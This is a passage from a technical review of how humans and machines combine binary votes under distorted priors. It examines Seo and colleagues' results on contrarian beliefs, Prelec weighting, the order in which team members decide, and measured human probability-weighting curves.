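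### Why the machine's best belief is contrarian

The people's best belief is open-minded because that makes their votes more informative. Hypothesis 0 has a probability of 0.3, but the machine should start from a belief of 0.737, as if that hypothesis were the more likely one. Seo and colleagues call this a contrarian belief and describe it as compensation for the people's bias.

It works because the machine uses its belief both to start the update and to interpret each vote. If it starts from 0.3, a vote of 0 counts for much more than a vote of 1, as in the two-agent example. If it starts from 0.737, a 1 counts for much more, because a 0 multiplies the odds of hypothesis 0 by only 1.3, while a 1 divides them by 4.7.

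With one adviser, a higher starting belief always gives the machine a higher belief after the vote. With two or more, a change in the starting belief also changes how the machine interprets the votes, and this second effect can outweigh the first. The next table shows the machine's belief in hypothesis 0 after the votes but before it uses its own reading. The people's belief is 0.396 throughout.

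| Votes | Correct value | Machine that starts from 0.300 | Machine that starts from 0.737 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two 0s | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| One of each | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Two 1s | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

The machine with the higher prior on hypothesis 0 ends up with the lower belief in it, whatever the votes, and is closer to the correct value in every row. Its wrong prior and its wrong reading of the votes nearly cancel. In the two-agent team, a closed-minded belief produced this effect. Here, moving the machine's prior further in that direction, to 0.1, would make a single 0 vote such strong evidence that a split vote would leave the machine at 0.58, even further from the correct 0.42.

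A contrarian belief therefore compensates for the machine's lack of information about how its advisers vote. If the machine has the true prior and the advisers' actual error rates, it needs no false belief, and the risk falls slightly further, to 0.1914.

### How much do Prelec advisers lose?

Seo and colleagues then fitted a Prelec curve to the people's best beliefs in the star arrangement. This time they left both α and β free, and they let the machine have any belief. Numerical instability limited the calculation to priors from 0.05 to 0.95, so it doesn't cover events as rare as the truck faults.

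With two advisers and equal costs, the largest extra risk is about 0.0015, at a prior of 0.35. The lowest possible risk there is 0.2053, so the increase is about 0.7%. For comparison, the team with accurate beliefs loses 0.0058 at a prior of 0.3. Seo and colleagues call the loss from the Prelec curve negligible and add that other weighting functions have similar shapes and would not change the finding much.

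From this they conclude that human irrationality "might be well-suited to group decision making" in a star arrangement. But the calculation shows only that the Prelec family contains a nearly optimal curve, because they chose the parameters to match the best beliefs instead of estimating them from people. Finding out whether people have that curve would require measuring their α and β.

The person who suits the role is closed-minded when deciding last and open-minded when advising, so someone with one fixed curve cannot suit both arrangements. *Errors in Learning from Others' Choices* (2021) provides tentative experimental evidence of the open-minded pattern. Participants' average reported belief after seeing evidence followed a curve much like the one in cumulative prospect theory, and the distortion was stronger when they learned from other people's choices. But the experiment measured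 beliefs after the evidence, whereas the model distorts only the prior.

### What happens with many advisers?

As the number of advisers grows, the best beliefs of the people and the machine move towards the balance point. In the limit, a single belief works for everyone at every prior. Seo and colleagues make this precise with the risk exponent b, which measures how fast the risk falls as advisers are added. With N advisers, the risk shrinks roughly like e^(−bN).

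The result builds on an engineering theorem from Tsitsiklis (1987), *Decentralized Detection by a Large Number of Sensors*, which considers many identical sensors that each send one bit to a centre. When there are only a few sensors, giving them different thresholds can work better. But with two hypotheses, a common threshold achieves the best possible error exponent as the number of sensors grows. The theory assumes that the centre knows the sensors' rules and that those rules are chosen only to improve the final decision.

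Seo and colleagues show that selfish agents with wrong beliefs can reach the same exponent. With normally distributed noise, they do so if all agents, including the machine, hold a belief equal to the balance point. When costs are equal, this means treating the two hypotheses as equally likely, even if one is much rarer. At a noise of 1, the exponent is 0.0793, so adding about nine advisers halves the risk.

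With enough votes, the true prior stops mattering because it counts only once. It adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, while every vote adds its own amount, so the votes together eventually outweigh both the prior and the machine's own reading. An adviser's beliefs still matter because they determine how informative each vote is. With normal noise, large numbers of votes are most useful at the balance point, where an adviser is equally likely to err in either direction.

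An adviser with a distorted prior can therefore still help the team achieve the best exponent, provided the distortion leads to this shared belief. However, two teams with the same exponent can have risks that differ by a constant factor, and a vote still conveys less than the evidence behind it. If the advisers could send their raw readings, the exponent would be 0.125, so about 63 readings could replace 100 votes.

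The result also depends on the advisers' errors being independent, because adding mechanics who all use the same faulty gauge won't drive the risk to zero. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which compares AI advice with a procedure that combines separate human and AI decisions, makes a similar assumption for simplicity.

### When a harmless distortion becomes a serious one

Under the theorem, only some distortions become harmless in a large enough group. Seo and colleagues divide the possible beliefs into three regions, assuming that all the people share one belief and the machine may have another. In the first region, the risk falls to zero. In the second, the machine ends up always choosing 1, and in the third, always 0. The machine's own evidence can't correct this, because the votes outweigh it.

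The next table applies their formulas to a prior of 0.1, with noise of 1 and equal costs.

| People's belief | Machine's belief | Outcome with many advisers | Extra advisers needed to halve the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Risk falls to 0 | About 56 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Risk falls to 0 | About 18 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Risk falls to 0 | About 9 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | Machine always chooses 1, risk 0.1 | – |
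| 0.2 | 0.1 | Machine always chooses 0, risk 0.9 | – |

Open-minded people do better in the first three rows. When the machine uses the same belief as they do, and so interprets their votes correctly, a shift from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the number of extra advisers needed by about two thirds.

The last row has the same people and a machine with the accurate prior, yet the team is wrong 90% of the time. The machine's model predicts that 99.7% of the votes will be 1s if hypothesis 1 is true and 95.5% if hypothesis 0 is true, so the votes count as evidence for hypothesis 1 only if more than about 98.4% of them are 1s. But the people vote 0 more often than the model predicts. Even when hypothesis 1 is true, only 97.0% of them vote 1, so the machine chooses hypothesis 0. In that case, it takes about 64 votes on average to cancel the machine's prior, which correctly favors hypothesis 1, and further votes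 tend to make the error worse.

Seo and colleagues show that, whatever belief the people share, giving the machine a belief that matches theirs is enough to drive the risk to zero. The people therefore don't have to perceive probabilities accurately, but the machine needs information about how they vote.

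## When does the design fail, and who should decide last

The losses described so far are small partly because the adviser's evidence was slightly better than the final decider's. Seo and colleagues also computed a case in which the adviser's noise is 1 and the final decider's is only 0.25. In the workshop, the final decider might be a manager who has test-driven the truck and also receives a flag from a crude program. In this case, the fitted Prelec curves raise the Bayes risk by as much as 0.0187, while accurate beliefs raise it by at most 0.0060. With the better-informed adviser, the fitted curves raised it less than accurate beliefs did, by 0.0009 compared with 0.0039.

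### Where the damage occurs

For this case, the conference paper by Seo and colleagues gives fitted β values of 1.05 for the adviser and 0.76 for the final decider, which imply α values of about 1.13 and 0.25. The roles have reversed, so the adviser is now slightly closed-minded and the final decider is extremely open-minded, treating a prior of 1% as if it were 33%.

The next table applies the risk formula to this team, with equal costs. The last column shows the risk if the final decider has the accurate prior and receives no advice.

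| True prior | Decider's best belief | Decider's fitted belief | Risk, best pair | Risk, fitted curves | Risk, accurate beliefs | Risk, decider alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.068 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.070 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.108 | 0.109 | 0.114 | 0.112 |
| 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.139 | 0.139 |
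| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.159 |

The loss of 0.0187 occurs near a prior of 0.01. A team that ignored its evidence and always chose hypothesis 1 would have a risk of 0.01 there. The team with fitted curves has nearly three times that risk. But at priors of 0.2 and 0.3, it does better than a team with accurate beliefs. So the distortion does serious harm when one hypothesis is very unlikely, but helps somewhat when the two are closer in probability.

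The fitting method also makes the result look worse for people than it is. Seo and colleagues chose the curves that come closest to the best beliefs rather than those with the lowest risk. The Prelec family includes the straight line of accurate beliefs, so it contains a pair of curves that never loses more than 0.0060. The calculation does show that a final decider with a very small α can do real damage, and that closeness to the best belief is a poor guide to risk. The decider's fitted belief is off by 0.29 at a prior of 0.3 and by 0.32 at a prior of 0.01, but the team loses about 0.002 in the first case and eight times as much in the second.

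The last two columns show that at priors of 0.1 and 0.2, a final decider with accurate beliefs does slightly worse with the machine's advice than without it. This happens because the decider assumes the noisy machine is as good a judge as they are.

### Why the best belief turns back on itself

Suppose the prior probability of hypothesis 0 is 0.3, and both the adviser and the final decider start with accurate beliefs. The decider assumes that the adviser raises a false alarm 28% of the time when hypothesis 0 is true. The actual rate is 64%, because a noisy adviser relies heavily on the prior and so usually sends a 1. The decider therefore treats a 1 as strong evidence when it is weak, and their belief in hypothesis 0 falls to 0.12 instead of 0.23.

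A higher starting belief corrects for this. If the decider starts from 0.74, a 1 from the adviser lowers their belief to 0.21, which is about right. A 0 now raises it to 0.89 instead of the correct 0.64, but the adviser sends a 0 in only about one case in six. So the best final decider leans towards the less likely hypothesis, much like the contrarian machine in the star arrangement.

This correction isn't useful at every prior. When the prior is very low, the decider expects a 1 anyway and gives it little weight. At a prior of ½, the decider overreacts equally to a 0 and a 1, so a shift in belief that helped with one would hurt with the other. The decider's best belief therefore rises to 0.74 at a prior of 0.3 and falls back to 0.50 at ½. No Prelec curve can do that, because every Prelec curve rises from left to right.

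Seo and colleagues describe the same problem from the adviser's side. The adviser's best belief crosses the true prior several times, while a Prelec curve with α other than 1 crosses it only once between 0 and 1. Theorem 5 connects the two descriptions by showing that the adviser's best belief equals the true prior exactly when the final decider's best belief equals the balance point, here ½. If the adviser's curve crosses three times, the decider's best belief must equal ½ at three different priors, which is impossible for an increasing curve.

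### When do the extra crossings appear?

Theorem 6 gives the priors at which the crossings occur. The original uses α and β for two quantities unrelated to the Prelec function, so they are renamed a and k here. With Φ as before and φ for the standard normal density, define

x = ln(c₁₀p₀ / (c₀₁(1 − p₀)))

a = 1/(2σ₁)

k = 1 − Φ(−1/(2σ₂)) / Φ(1/(2σ₂))

The variable x measures how far the prior is from the balance point, where x = 0. The constant a depends only on the adviser's noise, and k only on the final decider's. k is close to 0 when the decider's evidence is very noisy and close to 1 when it is very precise. The adviser's best belief equals the true prior when

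e^x = [1 − kΦ(a − σ₁x)] / [1 − kΦ(a + σ₁x)]

The balance point always solves this equation. Corollary 2 gives a condition under which there are at least two more solutions:

2kσ₁φ(a) / (1 − kΦ(a)) > 1

At x = 0, the slope of the right side of the equation equals the left side of the condition, and the slope of e^x is 1. If the condition holds, the right side at first rises faster than e^x. But it can never exceed 1/(1 − k), while e^x grows without limit, so e^x eventually overtakes it. This gives one crossing above the balance point and, by symmetry, another below it.

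For noise levels of 1 and 0.25, the calculation runs as follows:

- σ₁ = 1 and σ₂ = 0.5, so a = 0.5, φ(a) = 0.352 and Φ(a) = 0.691.
- k = 1 − 0.159/0.841 = 0.811.
- The numerator is 2 × 0.811 × 1 × 0.352 = 0.571.
- The denominator is 1 − 0.811 × 0.691 = 0.439.
- The ratio is 1.30, so the condition holds.

Solving the equation numerically for equal costs puts the crossings at priors of about 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80. (Anyone who wants to use these formulas should take them from the journal paper, because the conference paper prints different ones, which fail for this example.)

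The ratio is 0.63 when both agents have a noise level of 1, and 0.56 for the team with noise levels of 0.8 and 1. If the adviser's noise stays at 1, the ratio exceeds 1 once the final decider's noise falls below about 0.42. A ratio above 1 is sufficient but not necessary for extra crossings, so a lower ratio doesn't rule them out.

### The advice on who should decide last

Seo and colleagues use these results to give design advice. A machine with less noise than the human can be an effective adviser, with the human making the final decision. If the machine has more noise, they suggest that the human advise and the machine decide. They call this second recommendation "perhaps counterintuitive" and limit it to humans whose beliefs don't follow the unusual best curve.

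In both cases, the agent with the worse evidence decides last. Most people would expect the opposite, since reducing the better evidence to a single bit seems wasteful.

The advice rests on how each kind of decider misjudges the adviser. A noisy decider underrates a precise adviser, which does little harm in this model, whereas a precise decider overrates a noisy one, which requires the strange belief curve described above. But the losses of 0.0009 and 0.0187 do not show which order has the lower risk, because each compares a team with the best that its own order and noise levels allow.

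Suppose a person has a noise of 0.25 and a machine has a noise of 1. The next table compares the person-last team, with its damaging fitted curves, with the machine-last team, given the best possible pair of beliefs. This comparison is biased towards the machine-last team, because a real person advising the machine won't usually hold the best belief.

| True prior | Person last, fitted curves | Machine last, best beliefs |
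|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.028 | 0.009 |
| 0.10 | 0.071 | 0.068 |
| 0.20 | 0.109 | 0.112 |
| 0.30 | 0.136 | 0.144 |
| 0.50 | 0.157 | 0.179 |

The advice holds at the two lowest priors, by a wide margin at 0.01. It fails at priors from 0.2 to 0.5, even though the person has the distorted beliefs that were supposed to justify it. At a prior of ½ the distortion does no harm in either order, so the entire difference of 0.022 comes from letting the noisier agent decide last. The machine-last team also does worse there than the person would do alone, at 0.159.

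If the person's distortion is this severe, a designer who deals with rare events, such as truck faults, therefore has some reason to consider the reversed order. When the possible outcomes are closer to equally likely, it is better under the model for the agent with better evidence to decide last.

### Engineers on the same question

Engineers had already studied the order of decisions in teams whose members all know the true prior and each other's error rates, and choose their decision rules together. In *Designing an Organization in a Hypothesis Testing Framework*, Papastavrou, Pothiawala and Athans (1989) computed examples with normally distributed evidence and found that the better decision-maker should usually go last. They also found exceptions, but in those cases the advantage of putting the worse decision-maker last was very small.

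Papastavrou and Athans, in *On Optimal Distributed Decision Architectures In A Hypothesis Testing Environment*, constructed an exception in which the better agent should advise rather than decide last, using evidence that takes only a few distinct values. When the likelihood ratio threshold is 1, the team errs 20% of the time if the better agent advises and 21.25% if the better agent decides last. With a threshold of 0.4, the better agent should decide last (17.86% against 18.29%). The same is true at a threshold of 1 if the adviser can send three messages instead of two. The right order can therefore depend on the prior, the costs and the number of possible messages, even when nobody's beliefs are distorted.

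In their numerical work, Papastavrou and Athans found no exception to the rule that the better agent should decide last for evidence with normal errors and the same variance under both hypotheses, the kind Seo and colleagues use. They could not prove the rule for that case, but they did prove it for exponentially distributed evidence. So in the normal case, the noisier machine's advantage at low priors seems to come from the agents' mistaken beliefs about each other, not from the structure of the team.

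### Kahneman's last word

Seo and colleagues cite Kahneman, the co-author of prospect theory, to support their interest in the order of decisions. He told a conference in April 2018, "You can combine humans and machines, provided that machines have the last word", according to MIT Sloan's *Should algorithms be in the driver's seat?*

Kahneman's reasons differ from theirs. He argued that people can supply useful impressions but combine information unreliably and override algorithms too often. An algorithm, unlike a person, always gives the same answer to the same case. In MIT IDE's *Where Humans Meet Machines* (2018), Kahneman describes giving six realistic cases to 50 underwriters at an insurance company. The researchers expected the underwriters to differ by 10% to 15%, but the actual difference was about 56%.

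On Kahneman's account, the machine should decide last because it is less noisy than the human. The rule of Seo and colleagues would make that same machine the adviser. Kahneman's remark therefore doesn't support their rule, because the two give the final decision to opposite kinds of machine.

The word "noise" also means slightly different things in the two accounts. Kahneman means disagreement between judgements of the same case. In the model, noise is error in the evidence, whether or not the error would recur. An algorithm that always misreads the same kind of truck has no noise in Kahneman's sense but may have a lot in the model's. A designer who wants to apply either rule has to measure how often the machine is wrong, because a consistent machine can still make many errors.

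Kahneman allowed for one kind of override, which he thought would be rare. If a bank's algorithm approves a loan and an employee notices that the applicant was once arrested for fraud, the employee should be able to stop the loan. In the model's terms, the employee has evidence so strong that it outweighs everything else.

### Can the person choose the right machine?

Suppose the final decider can choose between two machines with the same noise but different beliefs. The machine with the lower belief in hypothesis 0 has a lower cut-off, so it sends a 1 more readily. The machines disagree only when the machine's reading falls between their cut-offs, and the disagreement matters only when the decider's own reading falls in the band where advice changes the outcome.

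Theorem 7 compares how likely this combination is under each hypothesis. The machine with the lower belief is the better choice if and only if

P(both readings fall in these ranges when 1 is true) / P(the same when 0 is true) ≥ c₁₀p₀ / (c₀₁(1 − p₀))

This is another likelihood ratio test, and its threshold depends on the true prior. A person who judges by their own belief uses q₂ in place of p₀, so they may pick the wrong machine.

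Seo and colleagues test this with one machine that has the true prior and one that has the best adviser's belief. The next table shows the theorem's results for a true prior of 0.3, equal costs, and a final decider who has the best belief for each pair of noise levels. The true threshold is 3/7, or about 0.43.

| Noise of machine and person | Beliefs of the two machines | Person's belief | Person's threshold | Likelihood ratio | Better machine | Person's choice |
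|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.30 and 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 1 and 0.5 | 0.30 and 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 1 and 0.25 | 0.24 and 0.30 | 0.74 | 2.8 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

When noise is equal, the person is closed-minded and picks the accurate machine, although the open-minded one would serve them better. Seo and colleagues find that a decider with the best belief always makes this mistake in this case. It raises the risk to 0.2228, above that of a team with two accurate beliefs, because the person's closed-mindedness no longer offsets an adviser's open-mindedness.

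In the second row, the person has less noise, is mildly open-minded, and picks the right machine. Seo and colleagues report that the best decider always picks the right machine at these noise levels. From this they conclude that a person with less noise than the machine and a suitably open-minded belief can organise the team well.

That conclusion may not hold when the person's evidence is much better than the machine's. In the third row, their best belief is so far from the true prior that they choose wrongly again. The conclusion is also in tension with the advice on order, because the person who can be trusted to choose a machine has less noise than the machine, and in that case Seo and colleagues would often have the machine decide last.

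In another version of the problem, the decider specifies the machine's belief freely instead of choosing between two. A decider who puts their own belief into the condition from Theorem 4 again gets the wrong answer. In the equal-noise example, a decider with a belief of 0.23 would choose a machine belief of 0.30, when the best is 0.38.

Seo and colleagues therefore want a "social planner", meaning someone who knows the true prior, to put the team together. The final decider can't do this reliably, because the same belief that helps them decide well can lead them to choose the wrong adviser. Telling them the true prior may not help either, because if their belief is a Prelec distortion of that number, as the model assumes, they will distort it again when they choose. In the workshop, the planner could be whoever has the fleet's maintenance records and can calculate how often trucks fail.

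### What if the person knows how good the machine is?

Most of these results depend on the final decider assuming that the adviser has the same noise and belief as they do. The next table shows results without this assumption for two agents with noise levels of 0.25 and 1, a prior of ½, equal costs and accurate beliefs.

| Who decides last | Decider assumes equal noise | Decider knows the adviser's error rates |
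|---|---|---|
| The less noisy agent | 0.157 | 0.140 |
| The noisier agent | 0.179 | 0.152 |

The less noisy agent alone would have a risk of 0.159, and a single agent with both raw readings would have 0.132. An unaware but precise decider gains almost nothing from the advice, while an informed one gets about two thirds of the possible benefit. Knowing the error rates lowers the risk by 0.017 in one order and 0.027 in the other, far more than the 0.0060 reduction that the best beliefs could give this team. The less noisy agent should still decide last.

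An informed decider's best belief is the true prior, so the strange belief curve also disappears. At a prior of 0.3, with a noise of 0.25 for the decider and 1 for the adviser, an informed team with accurate beliefs has a risk of 0.126, compared with 0.134 for the best pair of beliefs in the original model.

Informed deciders can also ignore a poor adviser. Papastavrou and colleagues found that as one agent's noise grows, the team's error levels off, because the better agent ends up deciding alone. But in Seo and colleagues' model, the final decider keeps treating the adviser as an equal, however bad it becomes.

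The assumption is harder to defend when a machine decides last than when a person does, because a machine can store its advisers' error rates. Experiments are needed to test whether people use a machine's published error rates correctly.

Knowing the error rates doesn't correct a distorted prior, though. When a person who treats a prior of 1% as 33% is paired with the fitted adviser, the adviser sends a 1 almost every time. If the person doesn't know the error rates, they treat each 1 as evidence, which happens to move their belief towards the truth. If they know the 1s are worthless, they ignore them and decide from the distorted prior alone, which raises the risk from 0.028 to 0.089.

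## Do real people distort probabilities in the direction the design needs?

Hardly anyone treats a prior of 1% as 33%. Seo and colleagues fitted the extreme curve that does this, and the curves that worked well, to the best beliefs rather than to data from people. Economists and psychologists have measured probability weighting curves in tens of thousands of people, so a designer can check how common the useful ones are.

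Most people are open-minded. This bias suits an adviser, but it is usually wrong for a final decider whose evidence is no better than the machine's. A more basic doubt is that the experiments measure how people weigh known probabilities when they choose, whereas the model depends on what people believe.

### The curves the design needs

Seo and colleagues print β for each fitted curve but not α. Since all these curves cross the diagonal at ½ when costs are equal, α follows from β:

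α = 1 − ln β / ln(ln 2)

For the adviser in the first team below, β is 0.91, so ln β is −0.094. Dividing by ln(ln 2), which is −0.367, gives 0.26, so α is 0.74. The published β values are rounded to two decimals, which changes α by no more than about 0.02.

| Noise of adviser and final decider | Adviser's β | Adviser's α | Final decider's β | Final decider's α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 1 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 1.15 | 1.38 |
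| 1 and 0.25 | 1.05 | 1.13 | 0.76 | 0.25 |

### What people's curves look like

*Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combines 812 estimates from 166 papers, which cover about 52,000 people in 69 countries. The papers use several weighting formulas, so Imai and colleagues put the curvature parameters on a common scale that corresponds roughly to Prelec's α. The average is 0.68 (95% credible interval 0.66 to 0.70), and the middle half of the raw estimates lies between 0.55 and 0.83.

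About 8% of the raw estimates are above 1, the closed-minded side. These estimates tend to be imprecise, and all of them fall below 1 once the statistical model adjusts for that. The model gives a 99.2% chance that the average in a new study of the same kind would be below 1.

Those are averages for groups, and a design has to work with individuals. In *All over the map*, l'Haridon and Vieider (2019) measured 2,939 students in 30 countries. Each student chose repeatedly between a gamble and a series of sure amounts, with gains of up to about €30 and losses of up to about €20, and was paid for one choice picked at random. L'Haridon and Vieider fitted the same two-parameter Prelec function that Seo and colleagues use:

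| | α | β | Fixed point | Belief for a prior of 0.3 | People with α below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | 0.602 | 0.908 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 82% |
| Losses | 0.641 | 0.941 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 76% |

The fixed points and beliefs follow from the published parameters. About one person in five is therefore closed-minded, but far fewer are closed-minded enough for the design. If the logarithm of α is normally distributed across people, which is close to what l'Haridon and Vieider's statistical model assumes, their figures imply that about 5% of people have an α above 1.38 for gains and about 8% do for losses. Only about 1% have an α below 0.25. By these estimates, few people resemble either of the final deciders that Seo and colleagues fitted.

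A designer would struggle to identify these people from their personnel files. Country accounts for a little over 30% of the variation in α, and gender, grades and field of study add little. Students with higher grades had slightly less distorted curves, by about 0.03 in α for each standard deviation in grades. But Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues (2019), in *Household Portfolio Underdiversification and Probability Weighting*, surveyed a representative sample of Americans and found that the open-minded pattern was slightly stronger among people with more education and better numerical reasoning, so a designer can't assume that numerate overseers are free of it.

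L'Haridon and Vieider used probabilities in steps of one eighth, so their curves are extrapolated below 12.5%, where the truck faults fall and a designer would most want data. They also estimated α from lists of sure amounts, a method that Imai and colleagues report gives values about 0.17 lower than choices between two options. A workshop manager chooses between two options, so the relevant α may be closer to 0.8 than to 0.6.

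Some evidence suggests the opposite. *Unusual Estimates of Probability Weighting Functions* (2023) uses only choices between two options and assumes no formula for the curve, and its estimates contradict the usual shape. Imai and colleagues also leave out experiments in which people learn the probabilities by sampling, many of which find the closed-minded pattern. For stated probabilities, though, most of the evidence favours an α well below 1.

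### Which place suits a typical person?

Seo and colleagues conclude from their fitted curves that people's natural biases are "effective for social learning" when the adviser has less noise. The measurements support this only for the adviser, because an average α of 0.6 to 0.7 is close to the 0.74 the adviser needs but far from the 1.38 the final decider needs.

The first of the two design recommendations calls for a closed-minded human to decide last, but such people are uncommon. The second is for a person to advise a noisier machine, a role that suits people's usual bias.

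A typical person with an α of 0.65 and a curve that crosses the diagonal at ½, which requires a β of 0.88, turns a prior of 0.3 into a belief of 0.37 and a prior of 0.1 into 0.22. To measure the effect of the mismatch, the next table applies the risk formula with noise of 1 for both agents and equal costs. Seo and colleagues published only the 0.2214, and the other risks are new calculations.

| Arrangement | Risk at a prior of 0.3 | Risk at a prior of 0.1 |
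|---|---|---|
| Both agents have accurate beliefs | 0.2214 | 0.0966 |
| Person last, machine has the true prior | 0.2225 | 0.1037 |
| Person last, machine's threshold adjusted to suit the person | 0.2217 | 0.1032 |
| Person first, machine has the true prior and assumes the person shares it | 0.2196 | 0.0971 |
| Person first, machine has the true prior and knows the person's error rates | 0.2180 | 0.0938 |

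At a prior of 0.3, the same distortion raises the risk when the person decides last and lowers it when the person advises. The differences are small. The best versions of the two orders differ in risk by 0.0037, or 37 wrong decisions in 10,000.

At a prior of 0.1, the gap grows to 94 in 10,000. With the person last, the team now does slightly worse than if it ignored all evidence and always chose hypothesis 1, which would give a risk of 0.1. The person is too ready to believe the unlikely hypothesis. The machine can do little about this because adjusting its threshold changes how often it sends a 0 or a 1, but not the prior the person uses.

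When the person votes first, most of the benefit at a prior of 0.1 depends on the machine using the person's actual error rates. A machine designed as if the person were accurate treats a 0 from them as very rare and gives it too much weight. After a 0, its belief in hypothesis 0 is 0.59, when the correct value is 0.39. Using the actual error rates corrects this and brings the risk below that of a team with accurate beliefs.

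The machine in the last row has information that the person didn't have in the second and third rows. Making the comparison fairer by giving the person the machine's true error rates makes the person-last team worse. At a prior of 0.3, its risk rises from 0.2225 to 0.2263. Without those rates, the person assumes that the machine leans towards hypothesis 0 as much as they do, so they treat its 1s as stronger evidence than they are. This happens to offset part of their own lean, and accurate error rates remove this offset.

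### What if the person has much better evidence?

The conclusion that typical people shouldn't decide last doesn't hold for every team. When the final decider's noise is 0.25 and the adviser's is 1, the best final decider is open-minded at low priors. Typical people are biased in that direction too, but less strongly than the fitted curve. The next table covers that team, with the same typical person deciding last and a machine that has the true prior.

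| True prior | Best pair | Accurate beliefs | Typical person last | Fitted Prelec curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.028 |
| 0.10 | 0.068 | 0.071 | 0.069 | 0.071 |
| 0.30 | 0.134 | 0.139 | 0.137 | 0.136 |

At priors of 0.1 and 0.3, the typical person does a little better than someone with an accurate belief, because their open-mindedness offsets part of their overconfidence in the machine. At a prior of 0.01, they treat a 1% chance as 9%, and the team's risk is about 40% higher than it needs to be. That loss matters to anyone who monitors rare faults, but it is less than a quarter of the 0.0187 loss under the fitted curves.

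So the alarming result for well-informed final deciders comes mostly from using an α of 0.25, which few people have. A typical person with much better evidence than the machine can decide last without much harm, unless one of the hypotheses is very unlikely.

### A weight in a choice or a belief about the world?

All these calculations treat w(p₀) as the person's belief. In their paper on the star arrangement, Seo and colleagues write that cumulative prospect theory "considers humans as Bayesian decision makers with prior being reweighted". But Tversky and Kahneman's weights apply to outcomes in a choice, not to beliefs.

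Both readings use the same formula, but they lead to different decisions. Suppose a person has seen all the evidence and puts the probability of hypothesis 0 at 40%. If both errors lead to the same loss, choosing 1 has a 40% chance of that loss and choosing 0 has a 60% chance. The person compares w(0.4) with w(0.6). Every weighting function increases with probability, so w(0.4) is smaller and the person chooses 1, just as someone with no distortion would.

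This holds for any α and β. If people distort probabilities only where they do in the original theory, probability weighting has no effect in any of the equal-cost examples. With noise of 1 and a prior of 0.3, the team would have a risk of 0.2214 in either order, the same as if both agents had accurate beliefs. The weighting curve affects decisions only when the costs differ, as with the manager who distorts the final probabilities and calls in nearly every truck.

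The experiments behind the measured α can't be used to tell which of the two readings is right, because they were designed to exclude one of them. Dimmock and colleagues explain that researchers who study betting or insurance markets struggle to separate probability weighting from mistaken beliefs. Someone who overpays for insurance may overweight a small risk or may think it is larger than it is. Dimmock and colleagues therefore told people in their own survey the exact chance of winning each lottery, so those who paid more than the expected value for a 5% chance knew it was 5%. An α from such a study describes a preference and doesn't show that the same person, told that 5% of trucks are faulty, would believe that 13% are.

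Some engineers separate the weight a risk gets in a decision from the estimate of its probability. *When Information is Worth the Risk* (2026), which concerns robots that explore hazardous places, uses the Prelec function to decide how much a risky path is worth but leaves the robot's estimates of where the hazards lie undistorted. An α below 1 makes the robot more cautious about rare hazards.

There is some evidence that beliefs themselves follow a similar curve. *Cognition Optimism and the Formation of Age Dependent Survival Beliefs* (2020) compares older Americans' stated chances of surviving to a given age with estimates based on actual deaths. People with low chances overestimated them and people with high chances underestimated them, and the paper models these beliefs with open-minded Prelec curves. Nobody had told the respondents their actual chances, so the result is more relevant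 to overseers who must estimate a base rate themselves than to a manager who has the fault rate on a screen.

### Base-rate neglect as a better foundation

Psychologists use a separate term, base-rate neglect, for giving a prior too little weight when evidence arrives. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a disease, and a patient tests positive on a test that is right 99% of the time. The probability that this patient is ill is only about 9%, but many people intuitively put it much higher.

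Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, use a model in which people add up log-odds with two weights:

log-odds after the evidence = ω₁ · (log-odds of the prior) + ω₂ · (log-odds from the evidence)

An ideal reasoner gives a weight of 1 to both the base rate (ω₁) and the evidence (ω₂), while a person who neglects the base rate has an ω₁ below 1. If ω₁ is 0.65 and ω₂ is 1, the person estimates the patient's probability of illness at 53% instead of 9%.

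This is almost the same as an open-minded belief. Multiplying the log-odds of a 0.3 prior by 0.65 changes the prior to 0.37, which is the typical person's belief in the calculations above. Seo and colleagues could therefore have based their model on base-rate neglect instead of cumulative prospect theory. People who neglect base rates distort the prior inside Bayesian updating, as the model's mathematics requires.

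To test the model, Ashinoff and colleagues showed participants two boxes of beads, one mostly blue and one mostly green. A computer picked one box at random and drew eight beads from it, and after each bead the participants estimated which box it was. In two online studies, recent beads influenced people more than earlier ones, and beads that contradicted their current belief changed their estimates more than beads that supported it. Both patterns follow from an ω₁ below 1.

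In this experiment, though, the "prior" is whatever the person believed before the latest bead, which suggests a wider distortion than the one in Seo and colleagues' team model. In that model, the final decider distorts only the original prior and then gives the advice its full perceived weight. But if a manager sees the program's flag before reading the driver's report, the flag becomes part of the prior, and a manager with a low ω₁ will discount it along with the fault rate.

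The weight on the evidence, ω₂, matters as much as the weight on the prior, ω₁. When costs are equal, the decision depends only on the sign of the total log-odds, so only the ratio of ω₁ to ω₂ counts. Someone who underweights the prior, but underweights the evidence more, therefore acts like a closed-minded decider. Ashinoff and colleagues illustrate their model with an ω₁ of 0.88 and, for boxes with a 60:40 mix, an ω₂ of 0.51, which matches the average in their earlier work. A person with these weights who made a single decision from their own evidence would treat a prior of 0.3 as if it were 0.19. This is on the closed-minded side and near the 0.23 that suits a final decider when noise is equal.

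*Errors in Learning from Others' Choices* gives another reason to take ω₂ seriously. In that experiment, a coin toss determined which of the two boxes was used, so the prior was ½, and a curve that crosses the diagonal at ½ leaves that prior unchanged. Any flattening in people's beliefs must therefore come mostly from how they handled the evidence. Since people discount prior knowledge in some experiments and new evidence in others, the direction of the resulting bias depends on which discount is larger, and an α estimated from lotteries can't show which is larger.

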